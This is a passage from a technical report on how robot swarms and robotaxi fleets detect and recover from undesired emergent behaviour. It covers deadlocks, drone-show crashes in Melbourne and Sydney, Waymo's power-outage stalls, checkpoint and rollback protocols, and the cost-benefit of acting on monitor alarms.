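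A small random push can separate the robots, but Grover and colleagues point out that it doesn't guarantee they will stay out of deadlock. They developed a procedure that provably gets the robots to their goals safely, and tested it with two and three robots. The analysis is hard to extend to more robots because the number of possible deadlocked arrangements rises very quickly. Grover, Liu and Sycara found in an earlier paper, *Deadlock Analysis and Resolution for Multi-Robot Systems (Extended Version)* (2019), that the complexity of the analysis grows roughly exponentially with the number of robots.

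Later researchers have tried to detect or prevent these deadlocks. *Adaptive Deadlock Avoidance for Decentralized Multi-agent Systems via CBF-inspired Risk Measurement* (2025) proposes an indicator of when the robots need to take special action. According to *A Predictive Cooperative Collision Avoidance for Multi-Robot Systems Using Control Barrier Function* (2025), two earlier methods avoid deadlock in small groups by making robots speed up or slow down along fixed paths, but cannot guarantee that every robot in a large group will arrive.

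Rostomyan, Savla and Ioannou (2026), in *A Coupled Control Barrier Function Approach to Deadlock-Free Multi-Robot Conflict Resolution*, instead design the controller to include preferences about which robot gives way. They prove that deadlock cannot occur if those preferences and the robots' ordinary controllers meet certain conditions. In simulation, the method also worked when robots failed. Because real robots have limited braking, the method needs a larger safety distance, which could be a problem in a narrow aisle.

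The Distributed Simplex Architecture also uses barrier functions. Its proof covers collision avoidance but not progress, so a flock that stood still forever would satisfy it. A swarm that uses either method also needs a measure of progress and a way to break a deadlock.

### Two drone shows that fell into the water

Accidents in drone light shows and robotaxi fleets give some evidence of how fallbacks work when hundreds of machines use them at once. They don't test the detection of emergent behaviour, because light-show drones follow scripted paths and robotaxi fleets are not strictly swarms.

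On 14 July 2023, an operator launched 500 drones over Victoria Harbour in Docklands, Melbourne. Each drone followed its own list of timed positions, as close as about 1.5 metres to its neighbours, and had no sensors to detect other drones. Within two and a half minutes, most of them were in the harbour or descending into it.

The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *Control issues and ditching involving RPA swarm of 500 Damoda Newton 2.2* (2025) traced the accident to wind. The drones could fly safely in winds of up to 8 metres a second. The control computer showed 9.9 metres a second about 20 seconds after the launch command, and 85 drones were reporting errors. The pilots did not know that the computer displayed the wind speed, and it had no alarm. About 36 seconds later the drones set off for the show area, where the wind reached 18.5 metres a second.

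The drones had several fallbacks, and the wind or the size of the swarm undermined each of them:

- Holding position required the motors to overcome the wind. The pilot ordered the whole swarm to do this, but most of the drones could not produce enough lift and slowly descended into the water.
- Returning to the launch site was suitable for one drone or a small group. The ATSB found that ordering the whole swarm back would probably have caused many collisions.
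- Landing directly below meant landing in the harbour.
- A drone that crossed the geofence, a virtual boundary round the show, would try to return. If it stayed outside, its motors would shut down and it would fall.

The operator lost 427 drones, of which divers recovered 236. The order to hold position would have been a sensible response to many other problems, such as an error in the script, but the wind prevented the drones from following it. By the time of the order, the swarm was probably already in a state from which holding position could not save it. A switching rule based on wind speed could have acted more than a minute earlier, before the drones left the launch area.

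The warnings also relied on failures being rare. The pilot had never seen more than one drone report an autopilot failure at a time, but now saw up to ten. The instructions were to bring back each drone that reported this error, which makes sense for a single drone but is much harder when hundreds of others are also in trouble.

The operator has since introduced test flights to measure the wind in the show area, and now requires the crew to decide at several points during a launch whether to continue. These decisions resemble a manual version of the simplex switching rule. The ATSB also recommended that the manufacturer add an alarm for excessive wind.

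The Vivid Sydney festival lost far fewer drones on 25 May 2026, when 89 of about 1,000 fell during a show at Cockle Bay. SkyMagic, which ran the show, told SBS News in *The 'anomaly' that derailed Vivid Sydney's biggest-ever drone show* that an unexpected change in radio frequency had made some drones' positions less accurate. Those drones began emergency landings. Some reached the geofence, where their motors shut down and they fell into the water. Inavate's *Vivid Sydney drone show suspended after technical fault sends drones into harbour* (2026) reports that the main fleet landed safely.

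On this account, the fallback did much of what it was meant to do. It sacrificed drones to keep them inside the boundary, the fault did not bring down the whole swarm, and nobody was hurt. But six drones came down on boardwalks and a bridge, according to Cove's *Vivid Sydney drone shows cancelled after Cockle Bay crash*. SkyMagic said none had left the safety boundary, but a witness quoted in Australian Aviation's *Earth-Bound* thought they were well outside their flying zone and said one fell within metres of people.

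A drone keeps moving sideways as it falls after its motors are shut off. A drone flying at 10 metres a second at a height of 100 metres takes about 4.5 seconds to land and travels some 45 metres sideways, ignoring air resistance. The area closed to the public therefore has to extend well beyond the geofence. At Docklands, the operator used the drones' height and top speed to calculate this distance.

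The ATSB (2026) opened an investigation into the Sydney accident and expected to complete it in the last quarter of the year. The explanation so far comes from the operator, so it is too early to say whether the drones could have landed more safely. Luis Mejias and Jonathan Roberts, in *A Mass Drone Failure in Australia Actually Shows How They Work* (2026), point out that an aircraft cannot pull over to the side of the road. They argue that autonomous aircraft need to find their own safe landing place, which is not always the nearest one. Drones in a swarm would also have to avoid all choosing the same place.

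### Waymo's cars in the San Francisco power cut

A driverless car can pull over, but may not do so in time. On 20 December 2025, a power cut put out traffic lights across San Francisco. Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) describes videos of Waymo's cars stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing.

The cars were designed to treat a junction with a dark traffic light as a four-way stop. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), they crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day. Sometimes, however, a car requested a confirmation check before continuing. Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution in its early days, and they had worked during smaller power cuts. This time, the cars sent so many requests that a backlog formed, and the delayed responses added to the congestion.

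Suppose Waymo could answer 20 requests a minute and normally received 10. If a power cut raised the number to 30, the queue would grow by 10 cars a minute. After half an hour, 300 cars would be waiting, and the newest would wait 15 minutes for an answer. Tests with one car at a dark junction would not reveal this, because its request would get an immediate reply.

Stopping to ask for help is a sensible fallback for one car. When much of the fleet did it at once, it became an undesired emergent behaviour, because all the cars depended on the same limited source of help. The same could happen to a robot swarm whose members all stopped and waited for one operator.

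Waymo eventually suspended the service and told its cars to pull over and park, which was better than stopping in the road. It then brought them back to their depots in waves, which avoided the extra traffic that a mass return can cause. But both steps depended on Waymo being able to reach its cars, and a swarm without a central controller would need rules for parking and taking turns.

Waymo has since begun giving its cars information about regional power cuts so that they can cross dark junctions more decisively. The cars can now treat a large power cut as a known problem with a planned response, which should reduce the number of requests but may not prepare the fleet for other emergencies. In Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), Philip Koopman, an engineering professor at Carnegie Mellon University, argued that regulators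 should now require proof that robotaxis can handle an earthquake. An earthquake could damage roads and phone networks as well as traffic lights, so the cars might have nowhere to pull over and no way to ask for help.

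## What can be rolled back, and what cannot?

A rollback returns a swarm to a recorded state in which it worked, so it can help even when nobody knows what went wrong. Waymo could probably have stopped the honking on the first morning by restoring the software its cars ran before it added the feature. But the cars would have lost their protection against low-speed collisions, and the rollback could not have undone the neighbours' lost sleep.

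### What a swarm has to save

A checkpoint is a saved state to which a system can return. For a swarm it can cover four different things.

| What the swarm restores | What it must have saved | What it cannot get back |
|---|---|---|
| Software version | The old program, on every robot or within reach of every robot | Time spent on the switch, and the effects of anything the robots did under the new program |
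| Settings and learned controllers | The old values, and the software version they belong to | Whatever the robots have learned since |
| Shared data | Matching copies from all the robots | Events since the save, such as deliveries |
| Physical arrangement | Each robot's position, load and route | Energy, time, damage from collisions, and goods that people have taken away |

Settings take up little space, so a swarm can keep many old copies. The fleet tool for DotBot, a project that makes small wheeled research robots, saves each position calibration in a timestamped file. An operator can send one file to every ready robot, and could restore an older calibration by sending its file. A bad calibration would spread just as easily. All the robots would then misjudge their positions in the same way, so comparing them with one another would not reveal the error.

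A learned controller is a set of numbers in a neural network. These numbers work only with software that gives the network the same measurements, in the same order, as during training, so a rollback has to restore the numbers and the software together.

Shared data can be restored exactly and still be wrong, because the world may have changed since it was saved. Suppose a cloakroom swarm saves its list of stored jackets at 9:00, returns jacket 41 to its owner at 9:05, and restores the list at 9:10. The list will show jacket 41 still in its box, and a robot may keep looking for it.

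Restoring an old value can also fail because the other robots overwrite it. Buzz, a programming language for robot swarms, keeps a copy of a shared data table on each robot. *From Design to Deployment* (St-Onge, Varadharajan and colleagues, 2020) explains that each entry carries a counter and the identity of the robot that last changed it, which lets the robots settle on the latest value. If a robot restored an entry with counter 7 while its neighbours held the same entry with counter 9, their version would replace it. To keep the old value, the robot would have to write it as a new entry with counter 10.

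### Why robots have to go back together

Suppose robots A, B and C are searching a building. They save their states at different times and send each other messages, which arrive immediately.

| Time in seconds | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | All three robots save |
| 9 | C sends a message to A |
| 10 | A saves |
| 11 | A tells B that it will search room 1 |
| 12 | B saves |
| 13 | B sends a message to C |
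| 14 | C saves |
| 15 | A fails |

Robot A restarts from the state it saved at 10 seconds, before it claimed room 1, and may well choose a different room. Robot B's save from 12 seconds still lists room 1 as taken. If A chooses a different room and B keeps that record, no robot will search room 1.

A and B have broken a rule given by Elnozahy, Alvisi and colleagues in *A Survey of Rollback-Recovery Protocols in Message-Passing Systems*: if one process has a record of receiving a message, the sender must have a record of sending it. B's save contains a message that A, once restored, has no record of sending, so B has to go back to its previous save, at 0. This erases B's record of sending a message at 13 seconds. C's save at 14 contains that message, so C also has to go back to 0. C then loses its record of sending a message at 9 seconds, which A's save at 10 contains, so A has to go back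 to 0 as well.

None of the three saves the robots made after the start was usable, a problem known as the domino effect. Without the message at 9 seconds, A could have kept its save at 10 seconds, but B and C would still have lost everything.

The rule applies in one direction only. If A has sent a message that B has not received, the state is still consistent, because the message could be on its way. The message may be lost after the restore, but Elnozahy and colleagues point out that on an unreliable link this is indistinguishable from an ordinary lost message. Most swarms already have to cope with lost messages.

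### Saving matching states

Chandy and Lamport's *Distributed Snapshots* describes a way to save matching states without stopping the system. One robot saves its state and immediately sends a marker to every robot it communicates with. When a robot receives its first marker, it saves its state and sends markers to its neighbours before sending anything else. It also records any message that arrives on another link before that link's marker, because the sender sent that message before saving its state.

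Suppose A starts a snapshot at 10 seconds. The snapshot marker reaches B before the message about room 1 does, so B's save doesn't contain the promise. C also saves shortly after 10 seconds. When A fails at 15 seconds, all three robots lose about 5 seconds of work instead of 15.

Chandy and Lamport designed the snapshot to detect conditions that persist once they arise, such as deadlock. A snapshot of the two robots at the doorway could show that each was waiting for the other to move. The same records could therefore help a monitor recognise the deadlock and help the swarm recover from it.

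Another method adds a number to ordinary messages instead of sending markers. After its save at 10 seconds, A labels its messages with a 1. B receives such a message at 11 seconds and has not yet made save number 1, so it saves before reading the message. C does the same when B's message arrives at 13 seconds, and the three saves form a matching set. Elnozahy and colleagues call this communication-induced checkpointing. It suits a swarm with little radio capacity, although a robot cannot choose when to save.

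A barrier is simpler than a snapshot. The robots stop, wait until no messages are in transit, save their state, and continue once all of them have reported. This takes longer than a snapshot because every robot waits for the slowest.

All of these methods were developed for computers on a network, and two of their usual assumptions may not hold for a swarm. The snapshot needs links that deliver every message in order, so robots with unreliable radios would have to acknowledge messages and resend lost ones. Recovery methods also generally assume that the network never splits. While a swarm is split, it cannot take a new snapshot of all its robots or tell them all to restore an old one.

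A snapshot whose messages match can still record positions that the robots never held at the same time. Suppose A saves while it is in a doorway, and its marker takes a second to reach B through other robots. In that second A drives out of the doorway and B drives in. B then saves, so the snapshot puts both robots in the same place. The messages match, but the robots cannot return to that arrangement. To make positions restorable, robots should stand still while they save, or save at an agreed time on synchronised clocks.

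### Where to keep the saves

A checkpoint has to survive the failure it is meant to repair. A computer can save its checkpoints to a disk, but if a robot breaks down in a collapsed building, its disk may be unrecoverable.

*Communication, Coordination and Organization of Practical Robot Swarms* (Varadharajan, 2022) describes SOUL, a system that pools the robots' unused memory. It cuts a large file into pieces, and the robots bid to store them. Varadharajan demonstrated it on ten physical robots for several uses, including backing up the state of a mission. In simulation, storing and retrieving a test image took around 100 control steps in a network of ten robots. It took around 1,000 steps when ten robots in a network of a thousand each shared an image at once.

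SOUL does not yet keep spare copies of the pieces, and Varadharajan notes that robot failures might cause data loss. If a checkpoint were spread over ten robots and each had a 5 per cent chance of failing before the swarm needed it, the whole checkpoint would have a 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 per cent, chance of surviving. Keeping two copies of each piece on different robots would raise this to about 98 per cent.

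### Updating software during a mission

In practice, researchers have come closer to rolling back a swarm's software than any other part of it, because they needed a way to change software during missions. Recalling every robot for each change is slow and may be impossible on a search-and-rescue mission.

A 2018 article by Varadharajan, St-Onge and colleagues, which Varadharajan's thesis reprints, describes an update system for swarms that run Buzz. An operator changes the program on any one robot, and the change then spreads as follows:

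1. The robot tests the new program in two stages, an initialisation test and a step test.
2. It compares the new program with the old one and packs the differences into an encrypted patch.
3. It goes into a safe waiting state and sends the patch to its neighbours, which test it, apply it, pass it on and wait as well.
4. When all the robots have reported that they hold the new version, they start running it together.

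The waiting state depends on the robot. MIST Lab's *OTA Updates for Robotic Swarms*, a supplement to the article, gives landing and hovering as examples for a quadcopter. No robot starts early because, according to the supplement, robots running different versions could put the swarm in an undetermined state, especially if the versions differ in how robots interact.

Sending only the differences between the old and new programs saves radio time when the change is small. When a program grew from 3.3 to 4.6 kilobytes, the encrypted patch was 2.5 kilobytes. When it grew to 17 kilobytes, the encrypted patch was 19.9 kilobytes, so sending the whole program unencrypted would have used less data. Encryption roughly doubled the size of each patch.

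The researchers simulated swarms of 10, 100 and 1,000 robots, with 30 runs for each combination of settings. When the robots stood in clusters and no messages were lost, even 1,000 robots updated in tens of seconds. Robots in a line, each linked only to its immediate neighbours, took between 10 seconds and several minutes, but they did not simulate a line of 1,000. Update times rose steeply when the radios lost messages.

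They then tested the system 30 times on four quadcopters. Patches of 1 to 6 kilobytes took between 10 and 100 seconds on average with the drones 2 metres apart. When the drones were more than 10 metres apart, an update took up to 280 seconds. Changing a few settings by hand had previously taken up to 10 minutes, because someone had to bring each drone back and connect to it. The system is faster, but an update that takes a minute or more is too slow to prevent a collision.

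### When an update fails

If the new program fails its tests on the robot where the operator changed it, that robot discards the update and notifies the operator. If a patch fails its tests on a robot that received it from a neighbour, the robot requests the patch again. If it fails a second time, or if any robot waits too long for the resent patch, the whole swarm automatically returns to the previous version. The system St-Onge and colleagues described in 2020 also has rollback strategies for failed updates.

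This is a real rollback, but only a failed or missing patch triggers it. The rule that makes two robots stop at a doorway works correctly as a program, and each robot runs the tests on itself, so the rule would pass both tests and the swarm would install and keep it.

A monitor on one robot could also start a rollback by restoring the old program there and letting it spread as a new version. Any robot can begin an update by changing its own copy of the program, and the others would accept this one because its version number would be higher. The researchers have not reported trying this.

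The robots would all have to return to an older version of the program together. To decrypt a patch, a robot needs a fingerprint calculated from the previous version of the program. A robot that rolled back on its own could not decrypt the next patch and would be stuck until someone intervened.

The automatic rollback also goes back only one version. A bad group behaviour may not appear until long after the update that caused it, for example on the first busy evening, and by then the swarm may have had two more updates. Varadharajan suggests adding a full version history, like the one programmers keep with Git.

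*RobOTAP* (Abadie, Alvarado-Marin and colleagues, 2024) also addresses reprogramming robot swarms by radio. DotBot's *OTAP* documentation describes dividing a robot's memory into two partitions. The running program downloads its replacement into the other partition in 128-byte pieces. The old program stays in place, and a small start-up program can run either one. On the development boards, a person chooses between them by pressing a button during start-up. This is a dependable way to recover one board, but a swarm of a hundred robots would need a radio command that does the same, and the start-up program would have to carry it out even if the new program had crashed.

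### The robot that never reports

In the Buzz barrier, each robot writes in the shared table its identity and the state it is ready to leave. The robots move on when the table has one entry for every robot in the swarm and all the entries list the same state. One robot that has crashed or is out of radio range can therefore hold up all the others.

In a large swarm, at least one robot is likely to fail to report. If each robot independently has a 1 per cent chance of failing to report, the chance that all of them report is 90 per cent in a swarm of ten, 37 per cent in a swarm of 100 and 0.004 per cent in a swarm of 1,000.

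St-Onge and colleagues added a time limit, after which a waiting robot resumes its previous behaviour. This prevents an endless wait but could leave the swarm running two behaviours at once. If the last report reached half the robots just before their time ran out and the other half just after, the first half would move on while the second half went back. Robots that move on leave a note in the table for the others, so a robot that had gone back could look for that note and follow them.

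Another option is to require fewer reports. When Varadharajan's robots pushed a large object together, the barrier required reports from 90 per cent of them. One missing robot makes little difference to that task, but in a software update of 50 robots, the same setting could leave five running the old program.

The robot count also has to be correct. MIST Lab's version counts the robots during the mission, so they can join and leave. But, as with *SyncSBC*, a group that has lost contact with the rest might count only its own members and switch without the others.

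In simulations by St-Onge and colleagues, with five runs per setting, six robots always got through the barrier, even when the radios lost 90 per cent of messages. At that rate of loss, however, only 70 per cent of the robots on average then managed to claim a position in a formation and fly to it. In four outdoor trials with five or six robots, the first robot took more than 150 seconds to reach its position because it had to wait for all the others to take off. A swarm that used a barrier for every checkpoint would spend much of its time waiting.

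### Driving backwards

Restoring an earlier physical arrangement means moving the robots. *Reversible Computation in Petri Nets* (2021) observes that many operations by single robots and swarms are naturally reversible. A mobile robot can drive back the way it came, and an assembly robot can take apart what it has put together.

Reversing a robot's program means undoing each command, starting with the last. If an arm closes its gripper on a part and then lifts it by 10 centimetres, the arm has to lower the part by 10 centimetres and then open the gripper. Running the same commands in the opposite order would raise the arm another 10 centimetres and then close a gripper that is already closed. *Towards Error Handling in a DSL for Robot Assembly Tasks* (2014) points out that most commercial controllers reverse only the order, so an operator has to judge whether each step can be reversed. It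 proposes a programming language that records this for each step, so that a robot could back out of an error by itself and try again. The second attempt may succeed because sensor readings and positions vary slightly between attempts.

Robots in a swarm have to coordinate when they reverse. Suppose five robots have driven one behind another into a dead end. If they all retrace their paths together at the same speeds, they will stay as far apart as they were on the way in and will not collide. But if the last robot to enter has broken down, it blocks the other four. A person may also have stepped behind them, and many robots detect obstacles better in front than behind.

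Small errors also add up. A robot that misjudges distance by 2 per cent will be off by 60 centimetres after reversing for 30 metres. A swarm that has used more than half its charge on the way out may not have enough left to return.

### Repairing what cannot be undone

Elnozahy and colleagues treat everything outside the computers as a process that can never roll back. Their examples are a printer, which cannot unprint a character, and a cash machine, which cannot recover the money it has paid out. A robot swarm has far more contact with the outside world than most computer systems, because its task is usually to move things.

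Under a precaution known as output commit, a system does something irreversible only after making sure that it could recover the state from which it acted. The cloakroom robots could record on several robots that jacket 41 is about to leave, and only then hand it over. After a rollback, the record would prompt the swarm to check whether the guest had received the jacket. This would slightly delay every handover.

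A compensating action deals with the effect after it has happened. If a robot gives a guest the wrong jacket, software cannot reverse the handover, but staff can ask for the jacket back and a robot can fetch the right one. The guest has still lost five minutes, so the earlier state is not restored, but the result is acceptable. Gribble (2004) lists such compensation as an alternative to saving a consistent state before every output.

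*MIO* (2025) uses compensating actions in a debugger that lets programmers step backwards through a program controlling physical devices. It builds on earlier work on industrial robots, which distinguishes directly reversible actions from indirectly reversible ones. A robot can directly reverse a movement by moving back. Letting go of a part is only indirectly reversible, because the robot has to find the part and grip it again, and the programmer has to supply that action.

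Designers have to plan compensation for each action in advance, but not for each cause of a mistake. The swarm can use the same action to retrieve a wrongly delivered jacket whether the mistake came from a bad sensor, a Byzantine robot or a new group behaviour. No compensating action is good enough for some effects, such as an injury, so the swarm has to prevent them.

### Why the trouble may come back

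A restored swarm is likely to repeat the behaviour if the cause is still there. Returning to an old program removes a rule added later, but it doesn't widen a doorway, dry a slippery floor or reduce the number of robots.

The saved state may also contain the cause of the failure. In *Exploring Failure Transparency and the Limits of Generic Recovery*, Lowell, Chandra and Chen (2000) examined this problem for ordinary computer programs. They found that a recovery system must save enough state to stay consistent with what users have already seen, but lose enough to avoid repeating the failure.

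Restoring a saved state doesn't help if the failure was already inevitable when the state was saved. Suppose two robots choose a doorway at random, both pick the same one, and save their state while they are still 5 metres from it. Every time they restore that state, they will drive to the same doorway and jam. If they had saved just before choosing, they might choose differently next time. Lowell and colleagues state a theorem that recovery is guaranteed to be possible only if the program never saves on a dangerous path, meaning one that leads inevitably to the failure. They also count a path as dangerous if the only way off it depends on a change in something unlikely to change, such as a full disk.

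The two requirements often conflict. For more than 90 per cent of the application faults studied, meeting the first requirement violated the second, so the program would fail again after recovery. For operating system faults, the figure was between 3 and 15 per cent. These percentages may not apply to swarms. Robots have noisy sensors and irregular message timing, which give a restored swarm more chances to behave differently the second time. But a swarm also tends strongly to return to some patterns, such as the ring that the one-bit circling program produces from many starting positions.

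Some recovery systems log every message and random event so that a failed process can replay them and regain its exact state. This is useful when one robot crashes, because it recovers its memory without forcing the others to roll back. But such detailed logging can make things worse when the problem is a jam, because an exact replay leads back to the same jam.

A swarm has to roll back further when its monitor takes longer to detect a problem. Suppose a swarm saves every 60 seconds and its monitor detects a jam 100 seconds after the cause arises. The newest save is less than 60 seconds old, so it contains the cause, and the one before it may too. The third is at least 120 seconds old and predates the cause, so the swarm needs to keep three saves.

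Several remedies that Lowell and colleagues suggest would also apply to robots. They advise having programs check their state for errors just before saving, and a swarm could skip saving while its monitor reports an anomaly. They also suggest saving only what is essential. The cloakroom swarm could keep its delivery records separate from its movement plans, and then restore plans from ten minutes ago without losing the record of which jackets it had returned.

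They also suggest adding randomness to the program, which would help at the doorway. Suppose both robots back away, and each waits a random time between 0 and 10 seconds before trying again. If a robot needs 2 seconds to get through, they will meet again only if their waits differ by less than 2 seconds. The probability of that is 1 − 0.8², or 36 per cent, and the probability of meeting three times in a row is about 5 per cent.

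### Has anyone rolled back an emergent behaviour?

Rollback triggered by an undesired emergent behaviour appears to be untested on physical swarms. The Buzz update system comes closest, but its published results include only how long updates took, not how often the swarm had to return to an old version or whether that worked. The methods for saving consistent states come from computer networks, where a system is usually restored because a process has stopped. Healthy robots can jam while all their processes are still running, so a monitor would have to start the recovery.

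Researchers could test rollback with existing equipment. They could give a small swarm a rule known to cause jams, then have a monitor detect the jam and spread the previous program through the update system. They would need to compare this with simply restarting the robots, since moving them apart might clear the jam whichever program they ran afterwards.

A jam that happens only sometimes can seem to have gone away after a rollback, so checking whether the rollback worked can take a long time. Suppose a swarm jams at random, once every ten hours on average. Even if the rollback had changed nothing, there would be a 61 per cent chance of five hours without a jam. The chance of a jam-free run would fall to 5 per cent only after about 30 hours.

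## How should a designer choose between these methods?

A designer needs at least one detection method and one response. Threshold triggers, anomaly detection and predictive simulation can detect or predict a problem, but they do not correct it. Planned responses, fallbacks and rollbacks change what the swarm does, but something else has to start them.

| Method | Prior knowledge needed | Speed | Computing and communication cost | Typical error | What it leaves unsolved |
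|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold trigger | A measurable sign of the behaviour, and a limit | Seconds | Low, but someone has to add up the robots' counts | Harmless stoppages set it off | Behaviours that don't change the measurement |
| Anomaly detection | Examples of normal behaviour, or a mostly healthy swarm | Ten seconds to several minutes | Moderate | Flags harmless novelty, or accepts a problem that all the robots share | Whether the anomaly is harmful |
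| Predictive simulation | An accurate model, and a definition of a bad outcome | Can warn in advance, often by only seconds | High | The prediction drifts away from reality | Causes missing from the model |
| Planned response | A description of the behaviour, and a tested remedy | Seconds for a new setting, longer for a repair | Low to moderate | Treats the wrong robot or the wrong cause | Behaviours nobody planned for |
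| Fallback | The harm to avoid, and the conditions in which the fallback is safe | Under a second for braking, minutes for a return to base | Low | Causes a new problem when all the robots use it at once | The cause, and how to restart the task |
| Rollback | A saved state from before the trouble | Seconds to minutes | High if the robots have to save and restore together | Restores a state that already contains the cause | Physical effects, and causes in the surroundings |

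These speeds and costs come from different robots doing different tasks, so the table is more useful for ruling methods out than for ranking them. For example, a rollback that takes a minute cannot prevent a collision.

### When is an alarm worth acting on?

Let p be the probability that the behaviour is truly harmful, C the cost of a needless intervention, and L the loss that a justified one avoids, after subtracting its own cost. Intervening gains L with probability p and wastes C with probability 1 − p. It is worthwhile when pL is greater than (1 − p)C, which is the same as

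p > C / (C + L)

Even with a good detector, p can be low if the behaviour is rare. Suppose the behaviour is present in 1 check in 1,000, and a monitor catches 95 per cent of cases and gives false alarms in 1 per cent of normal checks. In 100,000 checks, the monitor catches 95 of the 100 cases and raises 999 false alarms in the other 99,900 checks. Only 95 of the 1,094 alarms are right, so p is about 9 per cent, and intervening is worthwhile only if L is more than about 10.5 times C.

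*The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025) writes the same calculation in terms of odds:

odds after an alarm = (detection rate / false alarm rate) × odds before it

Here that is 95 × 1/999, or about 0.095. People who look only at the 95 conclude that the alarm is almost certainly right. In 2000, Stefan Axelsson warned of this mistake with software that detects computer intruders. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) found that most such detectors still had a false alarm rate of around one in a hundred, the same as in this example.

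Reducing false alarms helps far more than catching the last few cases. Even if the monitor caught every case, only 9 per cent of its alarms would be correct. If it gave false alarms in 0.1 per cent of normal checks instead of 1 per cent, 49 per cent of its alarms would be correct.

The behaviour's frequency is usually the least certain number, and for an unknown behaviour it can only be a guess. If the behaviour were present in 1 check in 10,000, L would have to be about 105 times C for a response to be worthwhile. A designer should repeat the calculation with several guesses and prefer responses that are worthwhile under most of them, which in practice means those with a low C.

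### Why mild responses should come first

Suppose the cloakroom monitor detects a possible jam at a doorway and has two possible responses. The figures below are invented and show how many jacket deliveries would be delayed.

| Response | Cost if needless (C) | Loss avoided if justified (L) | Better than doing nothing when p exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold back robots heading for the doorway for 30 seconds | 2 | 30 | 6% |
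| Stop every robot while staff clear the aisles | 40 | 60 | 40% |

After one alarm from the example monitor, p is about 9 per cent, which is high enough to justify holding a few robots back but not stopping all of them. If a second check also raises an alarm, and its errors are independent of the first, p rises to 90 per cent and stopping the swarm is the better choice. The rule compares each response only with doing nothing. When the two responses are compared with each other, these figures favour a full stop only if p is above 56 per cent.

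The second check is much less informative if it repeats the errors of the first. If half of all false alarms recur at the next check, for instance because the same guest is still standing in the aisle, p rises only to 15 per cent. The second check should therefore measure something else, such as deliveries per minute. When counting stationary robots, the monitor must also exclude those it is holding back, or its own response will look like a growing jam.

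A mild response has to have low overhead and also be easy to undo. Robots can resume their routes after 30 seconds, but a swarm that expels a robot on weak evidence may lose an honest member, as happened in the voting experiments.

Imminent collisions are an exception because they leave no time for a second check. If needless braking delays one delivery and a collision is as bad as 1,000 delayed deliveries, the robot should brake even when the probability of a collision is only 0.1 per cent.

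### Neglect benevolence

If a response does not help at once, an operator may send another command, which can make things worse. A swarm may do better if its operator waits before giving a new command, an effect called neglect benevolence. *Investigating Neglect Benevolence and Communication Latency During Human-Swarm Interaction* (Walker, Nunnally and colleagues, 2012) studied this effect with 21 people, who each guided 40 simulated robots around a 100 m by 100 m area to find targets. A target counted only if at least six robots detected it at the same time, so the robots had to stay together.

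The operator sent all the robots a direction, which each robot misjudged by a random amount. Every two seconds, the robots adopted the average heading of themselves and their neighbours, so the errors gradually evened out. Each new command brought the errors back. Suppose the headings are spread over 40 degrees after a command and each round of averaging halves the spread. The spread then falls to 2.5 degrees after eight seconds. But if the operator sends a new command every four seconds, it never falls below 10 degrees.

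Each person did the task three times: with no delay, with a 10-second delay in each direction, and with the same delay plus a display that predicted where the robots would be.

| Average result | No delay | Delay | Delay with prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commands sent | 27.8 | 17.8 | 18.9 |
| Connectivity of the swarm | 0.084 | 0.111 | 0.116 |
| Targets found, out of 40 | 19.9 | 16.7 | 18.9 |

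With the delay, people waited to see what a command had done before sending another. The swarm held together better, but people found fewer targets. The predictive display recovered most of that loss, even though people still sent few commands. The experiment is good evidence that waiting helps a swarm stay connected, but weak evidence that it improves task performance. Walker's doctoral thesis, *Improving Operator Recognition and Prediction of Emergent Swarm Behaviors* (2017), later summarised the result as lower performance by operators who sent frequent commands, but the published figures show this only for connectivity, not for targets found.

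*Neglect Benevolence in Human Control of Robotic Swarms* (Nagavalli, Luo and colleagues, 2014) proved that waiting before acting can help in a class of linear systems, and gave an algorithm for calculating the best time to act. *Bounds of Neglect Benevolence in Input Timing for Human Interaction* (Nagavalli, Chien and colleagues, 2015) found in an experiment that people can learn to come close to the best time. Displays that clearly show the robots' progress towards agreement could improve their timing.

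An automatic monitor also needs to wait before checking whether a change has worked. If robots take 20 seconds to spread out after a change of spacing, a monitor that checks after five will register a failure and may start a stronger, unnecessary response. Designers can measure this settling time in trials and set the monitor to wait that long. Waiting helps only if the swarm is recovering, and it will not free two robots stuck at a doorway, so the wait needs a limit. The monitor should also cut the wait short if collisions or other harms increase.

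### How well do people recognise what a swarm is doing?

Many designs rely on a person to confirm an alarm. Walker's thesis tested how well 72 people could recognise gathering, flocking and spreading out in 20-second videos of 2,048 simulated robots. In each video, some robots followed the behaviour and the rest moved at random. After each correct answer, the next video of that behaviour contained more random robots. On average, people could still recognise a behaviour when 85 per cent of the robots were moving at random. Gathering was the easiest to recognise, and watching for longer clearly helped only with flocking.

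People did worse when every robot moved at random, which suggests that they sometimes saw patterns that were not there. An operator who makes this mistake confirms a false alarm. The comparison is a little unfair, because the videos of real patterns included easy ones. The participants also knew which three behaviours to look for, so the experiment does not show how well people would recognise an unfamiliar one.

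Physical robots may be harder to read than dots on a screen. *Reality and Perceptual Gaps in Expressive Swarm Robotics* (2026) compared three other behaviours, including one in which robots pursue each other in a cycle, on small tabletop robots, drones and human-sized robots. The behaviours took markedly different physical forms across the types of robot, and the drones' directions of movement differed much less between behaviours.

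An operator may not need to see every robot. *The Effect of Display Type on Operator Prediction of Future Swarm States* (Walker, Lewis and Sycara, 2016) found that people predicted a swarm's future state as accurately from its average position and an ellipse drawn round it as from a full display. Showing only a few selected robots worked less well. In the version described in Walker's thesis, the summary uses 34 numbers per update, compared with 768 for a full display of 256 robots. But five robots stuck in a doorway would hardly change the ellipse, so the operator would also need a way to look at individual robots.

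Even experts can disagree about why a swarm is behaving as it is. In *Outlining the design space of eXplainable swarm (xSwarm)*, Naiseh, Soorati and Ramchurn asked 26 swarm specialists why a swarm of rescue drones might suddenly have stopped on its way to a destination. Some offered harmless explanations, such as charging or avoiding obstacles. An alarm that reported each robot's battery level and what it was waiting for would help an operator tell a planned stop from a jam.

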